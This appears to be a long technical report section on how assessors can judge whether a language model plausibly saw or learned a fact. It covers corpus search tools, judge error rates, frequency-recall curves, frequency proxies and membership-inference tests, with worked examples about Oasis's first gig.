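Gu and colleagues also grouped the supported questions by how many documents had passed the judge: rare (1 to 5), low (6 to 20), medium (21 to 50) and high (51 or more). Accuracy more than doubled from the rare group to the high group. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, showed no such increase, but they answered fewer than 1% of supported questions. Because the search stops at 100 documents, the high group can include both facts with 60 mentions and facts with 60,000.

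The 1.9-billion-parameter model failed on about four in five of the Natural Questions items whose answers were in its corpus, so for a model this small, a fact's presence in the training data is weak evidence that the model stored it.

### Facts that a search misses

Exact search misses pages that word the fact differently. A search for "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" will not match a page stating that the band "made its live debut upstairs at the Boardwalk". Names can vary too, and a writer might use "the Gallagher brothers' group" instead of "Oasis". In other languages, even the answer may be written differently. A French page about the last Moon walk will have "décembre 1972", not "December 1972". infini-gram mini is also case-sensitive, so a search for "boardwalk" won't find "Boardwalk".

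Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, tested whether OLMoTrace could find the source of a piece of code after small changes in wording. They took fragments from 100,000 known snippets and replaced some of the recurring names with random strings, much as a programmer might rename variables. Each search scored 1 if the original snippet ranked first, a half if it ranked second, a third if it ranked third, and so on. On fragments of 60 tokens, OLMoTrace averaged 44.3%, while their own method, which compares overall similarity before looking for shared pieces, averaged 89.6%.

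Each renamed variable in a piece of code breaks a long match into short ones that many other snippets share. On seven-token fragments, which seldom contain a renamed variable, OLMoTrace scored 26.1%, against 10.5% for the method it was compared with. This result is for code and may not carry over to prose, but it suggests searching for a few distinctive words instead of a whole sentence.

infini-gram allows this with queries such as "Oasis AND Boardwalk", which by default finds places where the two words occur within 100 tokens of each other. Alternatives can be added with OR. In "Oasis OR Gallagher AND Boardwalk", the service groups the two names first, so the query finds either name near "Boardwalk". An assessor still has to read the results, since a holiday resort called Oasis may well have a boardwalk.

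These queries can return a count of zero even when matching documents exist. If a word has more than 50,000 matches, the service checks only a random 50,000 of the documents containing it. Suppose a million documents contain "Oasis" and ten of them mention the Boardwalk nearby. The sample includes 5% of the million, so it misses all ten with probability 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. Raising the limit to its maximum of 500,000 cuts that to 0.1%. The service marks counts based on a sample as approximate.

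### Judge errors add up

A language model that reads passages can recognise a paraphrase, but it sometimes accepts a passage that doesn't answer the question. Each additional passage gives it another chance to do so. Suppose that the judge wrongly accepts 5% of irrelevant passages, that its errors are independent, and that a search returns 20 irrelevant passages. The probability of at least one false yes is:

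$$1-(1-0.05)^{20}=1-0.36=0.64$$

A judge that correctly rejects 95% of irrelevant passages will therefore wrongly label 64% of such questions as supported. To lower that rate to 5%, the judge could accept at most about 0.26% of irrelevant passages.

A real judge's errors are not independent. If it misreads the question, it may accept many similar passages for the same reason, and web corpora contain many near-copies of the same page. For a given error rate per passage, this clustering makes a question less likely to get any false yes. The problem is still worse for common answers, because "South Carolina" or "Paris" will turn up in far more irrelevant passages than "Max Shippee", an actor whose name answers one of the unsupported questions.

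Mistaken rejections, by contrast, matter less when more passages state the fact. If the judge wrongly rejects 20% of the passages that state a fact, it will miss a fact with one such passage 20% of the time, but a fact with five only 0.03% of the time, again assuming independence. The method therefore tends to find false support for facts with common answers and to miss facts that the corpus states only once.

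Requiring two accepted passages would cut the 64% to 26%, but it would also exclude every fact with a single source. This trade-off matters for honesty benchmarks such as TIP-TriviaQA, which need thousands of questions labeled automatically. Someone investigating a single abstention can instead read every passage the judge accepted.

### When a hit is good evidence

So far, the assessor has searched the corpus the model learned from. For a closed model, the assessor has to search a stand-in corpus and also judge whether a fact found there is likely to be in the hidden one. The two corpora probably overlap. Xu and colleagues write that developers train modern models mainly on text sampled from huge collections such as Common Crawl, and the thesis *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* calls Common Crawl the main source of training data for language models.

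Developers keep only part of what they collect, so a fact is much more likely to reach the corpus if many pages state it. If a developer kept each page with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, a fact on one page would have a 10% chance of reaching the corpus, and a fact on 50 pages would have a 99.5% chance. Real filters do not choose pages independently. A filter that removes celebrity news, for instance, might drop most pages about Oasis.

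In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions about the first shows of famous bands, a closed model's corpus states the answers to 800, so the odds that it states any given answer are 4:1. The assessor searches a stand-in corpus and finds the Boardwalk fact on at least 50 unrelated websites. If 60% of the facts in the hidden corpus appear that widely in the stand-in, but only 3% of the facts missing from the hidden corpus do, the likelihood ratio for exposure is 0.60 ÷ 0.03, or 20. The odds that the hidden corpus states the Boardwalk fact then rise from 4:1 to 80:1, and the probability rises from 80% to almost 99%.

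The evidence would have been weaker if the assessor had found only one page. If a search finds at least one page for 90% of the facts in the hidden corpus and for 40% of the others, the likelihood ratio is 2.25, and the probability that the fact is in the hidden corpus rises only from 80% to 90%.

The page must also be old enough for the model to have learned from it. The Common Crawl snapshots in infini-gram mini date from 2025, after Gemma 3's stated cutoff of August 2024, so a hit there counts only if the page existed before the cutoff. For the court verdict of June 2024, an assessor could search Infini-News for articles crawled that year and check their publication dates. Infini-News counts occurrences rather than articles, and its index deliberately keeps duplicates, so one agency report on 50 newspaper sites would count as 50 hits.

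When a question comes from a published benchmark, the search should also cover the question itself. Xu and colleagues found that web crawls contain many benchmark questions, usually with the correct answers, so a model may have learned an obscure fact from a copy of the test.

### Why a miss is weaker evidence

Nierbeck and Goodyear (2026) write in *Tiny model, full provenance* that developers assemble training corpora from dozens or hundreds of sources. A public web crawl covers only some of these. A developer may have licensed a biography of Oasis that no crawler could reach. It may also have used synthetic data (text written by another model), which could repeat a fact from a private source in many new forms. OpenAI mentions both data from partners and synthetic data in its Californian disclosure.

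A developer's private filter may keep pages that a public filter discards. FineWeb-Edu keeps educational pages, so the absence of a rock band's first gig from it would be very weak evidence that the hidden corpus lacks it too. An unfiltered crawl gives better evidence of absence, but it also has gaps. Lazzaroni and colleagues report that their archive has fewer articles per month from 2023 onward, perhaps because many news publishers began to block Common Crawl's crawler that year. A publisher that blocks the crawler may still sell its articles to a developer.

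Consider the first show of a little-known band, and suppose an assessor gives a 50% chance that the hidden corpus states where it took place. Assume the following about facts this obscure:

- Of those in the hidden corpus, half are also in the stand-in corpus.
- Of those missing from the hidden corpus, 10% are in the stand-in corpus.
- The search finds 70% of the facts that the stand-in corpus contains, and the assessor weeds out all false matches by reading.

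If the hidden corpus contains the fact, the search finds it with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and misses it with probability 0.65. If the hidden corpus lacks the fact, these probabilities are 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 and 0.93. The likelihood ratio of a miss is therefore 0.65 ÷ 0.93 = 0.70, which lowers the probability of exposure from 50% to 41%.

If the assessor could search the training corpus itself with the same tool, a miss would have a ratio of 0.30 and would lower the probability to 23%. The probability would stay that high because the search is imperfect, and the difference between 23% and 41% comes from searching a different corpus.

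The seven Common Crawl snapshots cover many of the same sites, and a licensed biography would be missing from all of them. Searching all seven therefore wouldn't justify raising 0.70 to the seventh power, which would lower the probability to about 8%. Searching a different kind of collection, such as scanned local newspapers, would add more evidence than searching another snapshot.

An assessor can replace some of these invented numbers with measured ones by treating a fully open model, such as OLMo 2, as if it were closed. For a few hundred questions of the same kind, the assessor would search RedPajama as the stand-in and then search OLMo 2's actual training data. Comparing the results would show how often a fact is in the training data when the RedPajama search finds it, and how often when the search misses it. The figures would probably overstate how informative a miss is for a commercial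 model, because its developer is likely to have more private sources than Ai2, which developed OLMo 2.

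## Estimating whether the fact was common enough to be learned

Even if a search suggests that the hidden corpus stated a fact, the model may not have learned it. An assessor who can estimate how often the corpus repeated the fact can apply the expectation standard and ask whether a model of this size would normally know it. The answer is a probability that can replace the invented starting estimate of 80% in the Boardwalk example.

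### How recall rises with frequency

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) made the standard measurement in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each question in two large trivia sets, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document counts if it mentions both Dante and Florence. They then asked the questions to models whose training data is public. BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000.

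Human annotators who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the rarest facts, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the web corpus C4, then trained another after deleting every relevant document for 100 questions from each frequency band, which removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents but barely changed on those that had lost few, because the original model couldn't answer most of them either.

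*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* extends the finding to 12 languages, using 1,197 facts and successive checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo 7B. After 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the logarithm of a fact's frequency correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled the fact. In English, the frequency threshold that best separated recalled facts from the rest was 108 documents, and predicting recall above that number was right 82% of the time.

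That rule does only slightly better than predicting recall every time, because the model recalled about 80% of the English facts. In Arabic the best threshold was 3,485 documents, with 83% accuracy. Practically all the errors there were facts that the model recalled despite a lower count, so the rule amounts to predicting failure nearly every time. Neither threshold marks a frequency at which learning happens. The researchers attribute most of the surprising successes to facts learned from English text, so a count in one language can understate how often a fact appeared in the training data.

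*From Data to Knowledge* fits a smooth curve in place of a threshold. The researchers trained eight models of 172 to 432 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tested them on BEAR, a set of multiple-choice questions. They modelled the probability of a correct answer after *x* mentions as:

$$F(x) = 1 - \left(L_0 + \frac{x_0}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}\right)$$

*L*₀ is the error rate that remains however often a fact is repeated, *x*₀ sets where the curve starts, and α measures how quickly a model improves with extra mentions. The best fit had *L*₀ = 0 and *x*₀ = 0.88 for all the models, and α ranged from 0.084 to 0.120. For the model with the highest α, which has 360 million parameters, the formula gives an accuracy of 12% at zero mentions (from guessing, or from mentions that the count missed), 34% at 10, 49% at 100 and 62% at 1,000.

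The formula greatly underestimates accuracy on common facts. That model's measured accuracy was 85.4% on facts with at least 1,024 mentions, but the formula predicts that accuracy only at about three million mentions. Most facts in the test are rare, so they have the most influence on the fit. An assessor would do better to use the measured accuracy for each frequency band.

### What counts as a mention

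All these figures depend on how the researchers counted. The simplest method is to search the text for a name, but the same name can refer to several things. "Buffalo" may be a city, a football team or an animal. *Entity linking* software uses the context to identify which one a passage refers to.

*LMEnt* measures how much this matters. It combines Wikipedia's hyperlinks with entity linking and software that works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. This method found more correct passages than string search did for 66% to 80% of entities, depending on the type of string search. Its precision stayed above 97% as it returned more passages, while the precision of a search for the exact name fell to 84%. Adding aliases and ignoring capitals should catch more mentions, but it cut the string search's precision to 27% because many aliases also mean something else.

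| Study | What it counts as one mention | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | a document with the linked subject and answer | many documents mention both but do not state the fact |
| *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* | a document with both names as text | languages that share a spelling also share a count |
| *From Data to Knowledge* | a sentence with both names or their aliases | facts spread over two sentences go uncounted |
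| *LMEnt* | a passage with the linked subject and answer | linking software sometimes picks the wrong entity |

When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 documents that their method had counted, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% were partly relevant, and 40% were no help. At that rate, about 33 of every 100 counted documents state the fact. Counting by sentence avoids some of this noise, but it would miss a fact split across two sentences, as in "Oasis formed in 1991. Their first gig was at the Boardwalk."

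An assessor should therefore compare a count only with a curve based on the same kind of count and test. At 100 mentions, the BEAR formula gives a 360-million-parameter model a score of 49%. A straight line between the two BLOOM figures, on a logarithmic scale, gives only 35% for a model almost 500 times larger. The small model's higher score doesn't mean it knows more, because it had to choose from a list of answers and its mentions were sentences in Wikipedia, not whole web documents.

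### The same fact under another name

A model's answer can also depend on which name the question uses, not just on how common the fact is. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) tested this with RedirectQA, a dataset built from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who looks up an alternative name to the right article. It covers 14,672 facts, each with questions using the article's title and at least one other name. Pythia-12B, for example, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms.

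In a pilot with 14,489 pairs of questions, changing the name changed whether Pythia-12B was right in 23.7% of pairs, usually for the worse. Of the 7,106 pairs the model got right under the article title, it got 40% wrong under the other name. Of the pairs it got wrong under the title, it got only 8% right under the other name. The main experiment covered 13 models, including GPT-4o mini, and none was fully consistent. Spelling differences did the least harm, while abbreviations and alternative names did much more.

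Nishida and colleagues also compared how often a corpus uses a particular name with how often it mentions the entity under any name. For article titles, the frequency of the title itself added almost nothing once they had accounted for the entity's total, but for alternative names, both frequencies usually mattered. The models seem to only partly combine what they learn under different names. If a question uses a nickname, an estimate based on the entity's total frequency will therefore overstate how likely the model is to know the answer.

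Their results also show that frequency is a weak predictor of whether a model will answer a single question correctly. Across ten models with public training data, the correlation between the logarithm of an entity's frequency and accuracy on individual questions was only 0.15 to 0.22. The 0.93 figure for OLMo 7B relates frequency to a probability, which researchers can estimate only by grouping similar facts, and grouping averages out everything else that makes one fact easier than another. Some of the gap between these figures also arises because Nishida and colleagues counted mentions of the subject alone, not of the subject with the answer.

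The order of the names in a question can also affect whether a model confirms a fact. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, asked OLMo 2 32B to confirm marriages between someone with at least 100,000 mentions in a public corpus and someone with fewer than 1,000. It confirmed 71% when the question named the famous person first ("Is A married to B?") and 45% when it named the obscure one first, though the facts and their frequency were the same. A model might therefore correctly answer where Oasis first played but fail to name the famous band that made its debut at the Boardwalk.

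### Proxies for a hidden count

For a closed model, the assessor must estimate the count from public sources. The most direct proxy is a count in a stand-in corpus. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for TriviaQA questions in five public corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between corpora, so a fact that is common in one web corpus is usually common in another. However, many TriviaQA questions concern facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents, and the researchers dropped questions with none, so the agreement may be worse for obscure facts. A search engine's estimated number of results is quicker to get, but outsiders can't check how the company calculates it.

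Wikipedia page views are even easier to look up, but they measure how much people read about something, not how much has been written about it. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) compared page views with the number of mentions in the 7.4 trillion tokens of training data behind OLMo 3. They sampled 5,000 entities of each of five types, such as people and products, and kept the 200 with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most. They also asked OLMo models to judge popularity by scoring one entity from 0 to 1,000 or choosing the more popular of two. The table gives rank correlations with the number of mentions, averaged over the five types.

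| Proxy | All 2,000 entities | Fewest mentions | Most mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| Scores from OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| Choices between pairs by OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

The correlations in the first column are high mainly because the study left out entities with a middling number of mentions. Suppose a proxy always ranked the 200 most-mentioned entities above the 200 least-mentioned, but ordered the entities within each group at random. Its rank correlation would be 0.75. The 0.755 for page views is therefore about what we would expect from a measure that separates famous entities from obscure ones and does little else. The 4,600 omitted entities of each type include most of those for which an assessor would need help.

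The model's own judgments ranked rare entities more accurately than page views did, especially when it compared them in pairs. An assessor can also try this with a closed model by asking it to compare the subject of a question with entities whose counts in a public corpus are known. But a correlation of 0.31 leaves most of the ordering unexplained, and only one family of models was judging its own training data.

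Another possible measure is the number of facts involving an entity in Wikidata, a public database. He et al. compared this number with the entity's mentions in Dolma, the public corpus used to train earlier OLMo models. The Pearson correlation between the logarithms of the two counts was 0.291, and the rank correlation was 0.255. These correlations may be low partly because the mentions were counted by searching for every alias of each entity as a string, the kind of search that performed worst in LMEnt. Even so, the result gives no reason to prefer Wikidata counts to page views.

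A more basic problem is that page views, Wikidata counts and popularity judgments describe an entity, while the assessor needs to know how often a particular fact about it appears. In the LMEnt experiments, the number of passages mentioning both subject and answer tracked recall better than the page views of either. Kandpal and colleagues found that when fewer than five documents mentioned the subject and answer together, the number of documents mentioning just one of them no longer predicted accuracy. Many people read about Oasis, but only texts about the band's early days are likely to mention the Boardwalk. Page views would make the question about its first show look as easy as "Who wrote 'Wonderwall'?"

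### From page views to a probability

Page views can still give a rough estimate if the assessor uses similar facts about subjects with similar page views. Suppose a model abstains when asked where a moderately well-known band played its first show. No published formula converts page views into document counts, so the assessor has to make one. They pick 100 bands with a similar number of page views and a known first venue. For each band, they count the documents that mention both the band and the venue in the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public corpus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the median is 170 documents and 80 of the 100 bands have between 17 and 1,700.

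The next step is to read these counts against the curve for BLOOM-176B. The English part of its training data was 490 gigabytes, or 59% of the size of the Pile, so the assessor multiplies the counts by 0.59. That gives a median of 100 documents and a range from 10 to 1,000. The straight line between BLOOM's accuracy at 10 documents (25%) and at 10,000 (taken as 55%) is:

$$p(n) = 0.25 + 0.10\,(\log_{10} n - 1)$$

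Each tenfold increase in documents adds 10 percentage points to the expected probability of recall, which is therefore 35% at the median, with a range from 25% to 45%. The assessor shouldn't reduce the counts to exclude documents that mention the band and venue without stating the fact, because the counts behind the BLOOM curve include such documents too.

The true uncertainty is wider than that range, which reflects only the spread in document counts. The curve also averages over many kinds of question, some much easier than others. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* that OLMo 7B, after seeing a few examples, could name a star's constellation 84% of the time, although star and constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. The formula gives 28% for that count. A lucky or educated guess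 is much easier with only 88 official constellations than it is for a band's first venue, so even 35% may be too high for the venue question.

By this estimate, a model like BLOOM would not normally know the venue, so abstaining would be correct by the expectation standard. But BLOOM dates from 2022, and the model that abstained may be far more capable.

### Why thresholds differ between models

Results from Merullo and colleagues suggest how much the required frequency can vary. They tested models for *linear representations* of relations such as "plays the instrument", where a single linear formula can turn the model's internal representation of any musician into that of the right instrument, such as Miles Davis into the trumpet. The formula worked almost perfectly once the subjects and answers of a relation had appeared together often enough, whether that happened early or late in training.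 The average number of joint appearances needed was about 1,000 for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 for OLMo 1B.

The smaller OLMo model needed four times as many appearances as the larger one. GPT-J needed twice as many as OLMo 7B despite being nearly the same size. The training data or method may therefore matter too, although the researchers counted appearances differently for GPT-J. These numbers are not minimums for recall, since OLMo 7B answered most questions about the constellation relation correctly even though that relation never came near the threshold.

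Simply shifting the curve can't correct for model size, because results differ on which facts extra size helps with. In the BEAR study, models with around 400 million parameters beat those with around 200 million on facts with fewer than 1,024 mentions, but did no better overall on more common ones. In LMEnt, going from 170 million to 1 billion parameters helped with facts that appeared in at least 100 passages and did little for rarer facts. The two results are compatible for facts with between about 100 and 1,000 mentions. For rarer facts, the difference may come from the tests, since a model that has partly learned a fact can pick it from a list before it can produce it unaided.

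Neither study is much evidence about a frontier model hundreds or thousands of times larger. Kandpal and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that a BLOOM model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That is over five million times the size of the largest model they tested, and the estimate assumes that only size changes. Developers can also train on more text, repeat their best sources or add synthetic data, so a page that appears once on the public web may contribute dozens of mentions to the hidden corpus. Frequency probably still matters at the frontier, since *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes failures on rare knowledge as persisting despite scaling. But a threshold measured on a small model doesn't show how rare a fact must be before a frontier model normally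 misses it.

Small models can still give a lower bound on what a frontier model should know. If several open models with a few billion parameters can name the venue, a frontier model should normally know it too. If they can't, the assessor has learned little about the frontier model.

To estimate the probability of recall for a frontier model, the assessor can skip the document counts and ask several models of the same generation the 100 questions about similar bands, telling them to guess if unsure. If five such models answer 70 correctly on average, with the worst at 60 and the best at 80, the expected probability of recall is about 70%, give or take 10 points. Without the instruction to guess, a generation of cautious models would abstain so often that any abstention would look normal. The figure includes some lucky guesses and leaves out rare facts that the models store but fail to recall,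 so it measures what such models can normally answer.

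## Testing whether a text was in the training data

The frequency of a fact in public text suggests whether a model had a good chance to learn it, but does not show which texts the developer trained the model on. In membership inference, an assessor takes a particular text, such as Radio X's article on Liam Gallagher, and judges from the model's response whether the text was in its training data. Texts in the training data are called *members*, and all others are *non-members*.

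*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) studied classifiers from commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's. It showed that an outsider could sometimes tell from a classifier's predictions whether a given record was in its training data. That is a serious privacy leak if the records are hospital discharges, and researchers still call these tests "attacks" for that reason. When a language model declines to answer a question about a fact, a reliable test would show whether any given page stating that fact was in its training data.

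### Scores for a single text

Each test computes a score *s* for a text *x* and a model *M*, and compares it with a threshold λ:

$$\text{prediction}(x;M)=\begin{cases}\text{member} & \text{if } s(x;M)\ge\lambda\\ \text{non-member} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more members. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUC, the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

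The simplest score is −*L<sub>M</sub>*(*x*), where *L<sub>M</sub>*(*x*) is the model's *loss*, the average negative log-probability of the tokens. The loss is also the logarithm of the perplexity that Cheng and colleagues used to date copies of Wikipedia. Pretraining lowers the loss on texts in the corpus, so members should have a lower loss, and so a higher score, than similar non-members.

Loss is hard to use as a test because it depends mostly on how predictable a text is. A legal disclaimer has a low loss and a surrealist poem has a high one, whether or not the model trained on them. Training has a small effect by comparison. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, one exposure lowered a document's loss by only 0.022 nats per token. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes several scores designed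 to make this effect easier to detect.

*Zlib* divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with the standard zlib program. Repetitive text has a low loss under any model, but it also compresses well. Song lyrics with a loss of 1.0 that compress to 150 bytes get the same score as an article with a loss of 2.0 that compresses to 300 bytes. The loss alone would make the lyrics look much more like a member.

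*Min-K%* averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely K% of tokens. Suppose a ten-token sentence about Oasis has eight tokens with a log-probability of −1, one with −5, and "Boardwalk" with −7. The loss is 2.0, and the Min-20% score is −6, the average of −5 and −7. If training on a page containing the sentence raises "Boardwalk" from −7 to −3, this lowers the loss by only 0.4 but raises the Min-20% score by 2.

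*Reference loss* is the tested model's loss on a text minus the loss of another, usually smaller, model on the same text. The subtraction makes text that is easy for every model less likely to be mistaken for training data. The comparison fails if the reference model also trained on the text, which is hard to rule out.

A much stronger version uses many reference models. In the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, the attacker trains models on random halves of a large pool of texts. For any given text, about half of the models trained on it and half didn't, so the attacker can see what losses to expect in each case. The score is the ratio of the two probabilities:

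$$s(x;M)=\frac{p(L_M(x)\mid x\text{ is a member})}{p(L_M(x)\mid x\text{ is a non-member})}$$

This is the likelihood ratio that Bayes' rule needs, so the score would directly give the strength of the evidence.

### Tests that need only text

When a model returns only text, the assessor can check how closely it reproduces a passage. In the n-gram coverage method of Hallinan and colleagues, the assessor gives the model the first half of the passage, samples 50 to 100 continuations, and compares each with the real second half. *Coverage* is the share of the real ending that consists of runs of at least *L* words also found in the continuation:

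$$\text{Cov}_L=\frac{\text{words of the real ending inside a shared run of }L\text{ or more words}}{\text{words in the real ending}}$$

Suppose the real ending is "the band first played at the Boardwalk in August 1991", and the model writes "Oasis made their debut at the Boardwalk in Manchester". With *L* set to 3, the shared run "at the Boardwalk in" covers four of the real ending's ten words, a coverage of 0.4. The assessor usually keeps the highest coverage among all the continuations, because one close match is stronger evidence than many poor ones.

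In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) estimate word probabilities when the model doesn't provide them. For each word in the passage, they give the model the preceding text, sample the next word several times, and count how often it matches the real one. Words with a similar meaning count as partial matches, since ten samples would otherwise give most words an estimate of zero. They then repeat the process twice, first putting text known to be in the training data before the passage, then text known not to be. These prefixes tend to shift the model's loss by different amounts depending on whether the passage was in the training data. A 32-word passage requires 960 queries, with ten samples per word under each of the three conditions.

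| Score | Access to the model | What else the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, zlib, Min-K% | probabilities for every token of a chosen text | nothing |
| Reference loss | the same | a similar model that did not train on the text |
| LiRA | the same | many models trained on similar data |
| N-gram coverage | text output | 50 to 100 continuations per passage |
| Word sampling | text output | hundreds of queries per passage, and known members and non-members |

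Open-weight models provide the access needed for the first three rows, although few assessors could afford to run LiRA. Closed services rarely allow any of the three. Niu and colleagues write that proprietary models such as ChatGPT and Claude typically return only text. Some of the OpenAI models that Hallinan and colleagues tested returned limited probabilities, but only for the text they generated. To compute the loss on the Radio X article, an assessor needs the probability of every word in it, including words the model would never have generated.

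### Why early results looked better than they were

WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, took its members from Wikipedia articles written before 2017 and its non-members from articles written after the start of 2023. For models trained between those dates, the labels were probably right. But an article's content could also reveal its age, as with one about a referendum in February 2023. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers trained a simple classifier on the words in each passage, with no access to any language model. It caught 94.7% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members, far better than the best membership test on that benchmark. A high score on WikiMIA may therefore show only that a test can distinguish old articles from new ones.

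Hallinan and colleagues tested n-gram coverage on GPT-4, a closed model. It gave an AUC of 0.84 on WikiMIA-24, an updated version of WikiMIA with the same kind of date split, but only 0.57 when they compared old and new versions of the same Wikipedia summaries. The date split may not explain the whole drop, because two versions of a summary share facts and phrases, which makes them harder to separate even for a good test.

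The same caution applies to Niu and colleagues' results for newer closed models. At a 5% false positive rate, their method detected 22.1% of members for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the WikiMIA-25 benchmark. If the benchmark's members and non-members differ in date, as they did in its predecessors, these figures overstate how well the method detects membership.

Filtering, like dates, can create such differences. To make sure that non-members are absent from the training data, researchers often discard those that overlap with it, which leaves unusually original texts. According to Wang and colleagues, a classifier that used only the texts' words reached an AUC of 0.86 on part of one benchmark filtered in this way.

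### Results with matched texts

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (October 2026) designed *OLMo-Detect* to remove these differences. It covers nine kinds of text from the training data of OLMo 2, including web pages, scientific papers, code and chat conversations. The texts that were not in the training data (non-members) come from the same sources as those that were (members). Where OLMo 2's developer had filtered a source by quality, the researchers chose non-members that had narrowly failed the filter and members that had narrowly passed. They also searched the training data with infini-gram and discarded any non-member that had 20% or more of its 13-token sequences there.

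They then chose members to match the remaining non-members in word frequencies, length and, where known, date. They searched for a matching set using simulated annealing, which repeatedly tries small changes and sometimes accepts a worse set to avoid getting stuck. As a check, they trained a words-only classifier on the matched texts. Its AUC was within 0.02 of 0.50 for every kind of text, so after filtering it could not use vocabulary to distinguish members from non-members.

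Of the 15 tests that needed no labelled examples, zlib had the highest average AUC, 0.68. The best of the three tests trained on labelled members and non-members also scored 0.68, but fell to 0.61 on kinds of text it had not been trained on. The table gives zlib's AUC by model size and by the training stage that used the text. Mid-training is a late stage in which the developer uses a smaller amount of selected text.

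| OLMo 2 model | Pretraining | Mid-training | Post-training | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 7B | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 13B | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 32B | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Among the unsupervised tests with an overall AUC of at least 0.60, their average AUC rose from 0.61 for the 1B model to 0.68 for the 13B model, but by only 0.01 more for the 32B model. Membership may therefore be no easier to detect in frontier models, though these are well outside the size range Shi and colleagues tested.

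The high mid-training scores come mainly from curated mathematics problems, which were written for a dataset rather than collected from the web. The better tests averaged 0.86 on these problems and 0.59 on everything else. Repetition doesn't explain the gap. The web pages scored only 0.62 even though each appeared nine times in the training data, while one set of mathematics problems scored 0.74 with an average of 1.5 appearances. Investigating the Oasis abstention would mean testing web pages, so the relevant figure is nearer 0.6 than 0.86.

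Shi and colleagues also replaced the matched members with random ones from the same sources. This changed AUCs by up to 0.42, in either direction. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised the AUC of the plain loss by 0.29 and lowered that of zlib by 0.31. An assessor who compares the Radio X article with poorly matched texts therefore can't be sure of the direction of the error.

CheckMIABench matches its texts more simply, by splitting shuffled training data at one point in training. Because of the shuffling, the texts a model processes before that point are, on average, like those it processes later. Wang and colleagues took a copy of each Pythia model saved at step 97,000 of 143,000 and treated the earlier texts as members and the later ones as non-members. Across six tests and five models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was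 significantly above 0.5. These AUCs are lower than those from OLMo-Detect, but the models were mostly smaller and the texts all came from pretraining, where zlib's AUC was only 0.57 on the smallest OLMo 2 model.

Results with LiRA indicate how much better scores might help. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used 128 reference models for most attacks. When models trained on each text once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 depending on model size, but it did not steadily rise or fall with size. For a 44-million-parameter model, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Texts used late in training were also easier to detect, which fits the finding by Banaei and colleagues that the effect of an exposure fades. So even an attacker who controls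 the training process gets only modest results on texts that the model trained on once.

### What a positive result is worth

An AUC can be turned into a likelihood ratio by assuming that the scores of members and non-members follow two normal curves of equal width. Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) use the same pair of curves to measure leaks of training data in *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining*. If *d* is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations, then:

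$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

An AUC of 0.68 corresponds to a *d* of 0.66, meaning that the centres of the member and non-member scores are 0.66 standard deviations apart. With the threshold midway between the centres, the test catches Φ(0.33), or 63%, of members, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal curve below *z*. It also wrongly flags 37% of non-members. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is therefore 0.63 ÷ 0.37, or 1.7. A stricter threshold makes a positive result more convincing but rarer.

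| AUC | Threshold | Members caught | Non-members flagged | Likelihood ratio | A 50% probability becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | midpoint | 63% | 37% | 1.7 | 63% |
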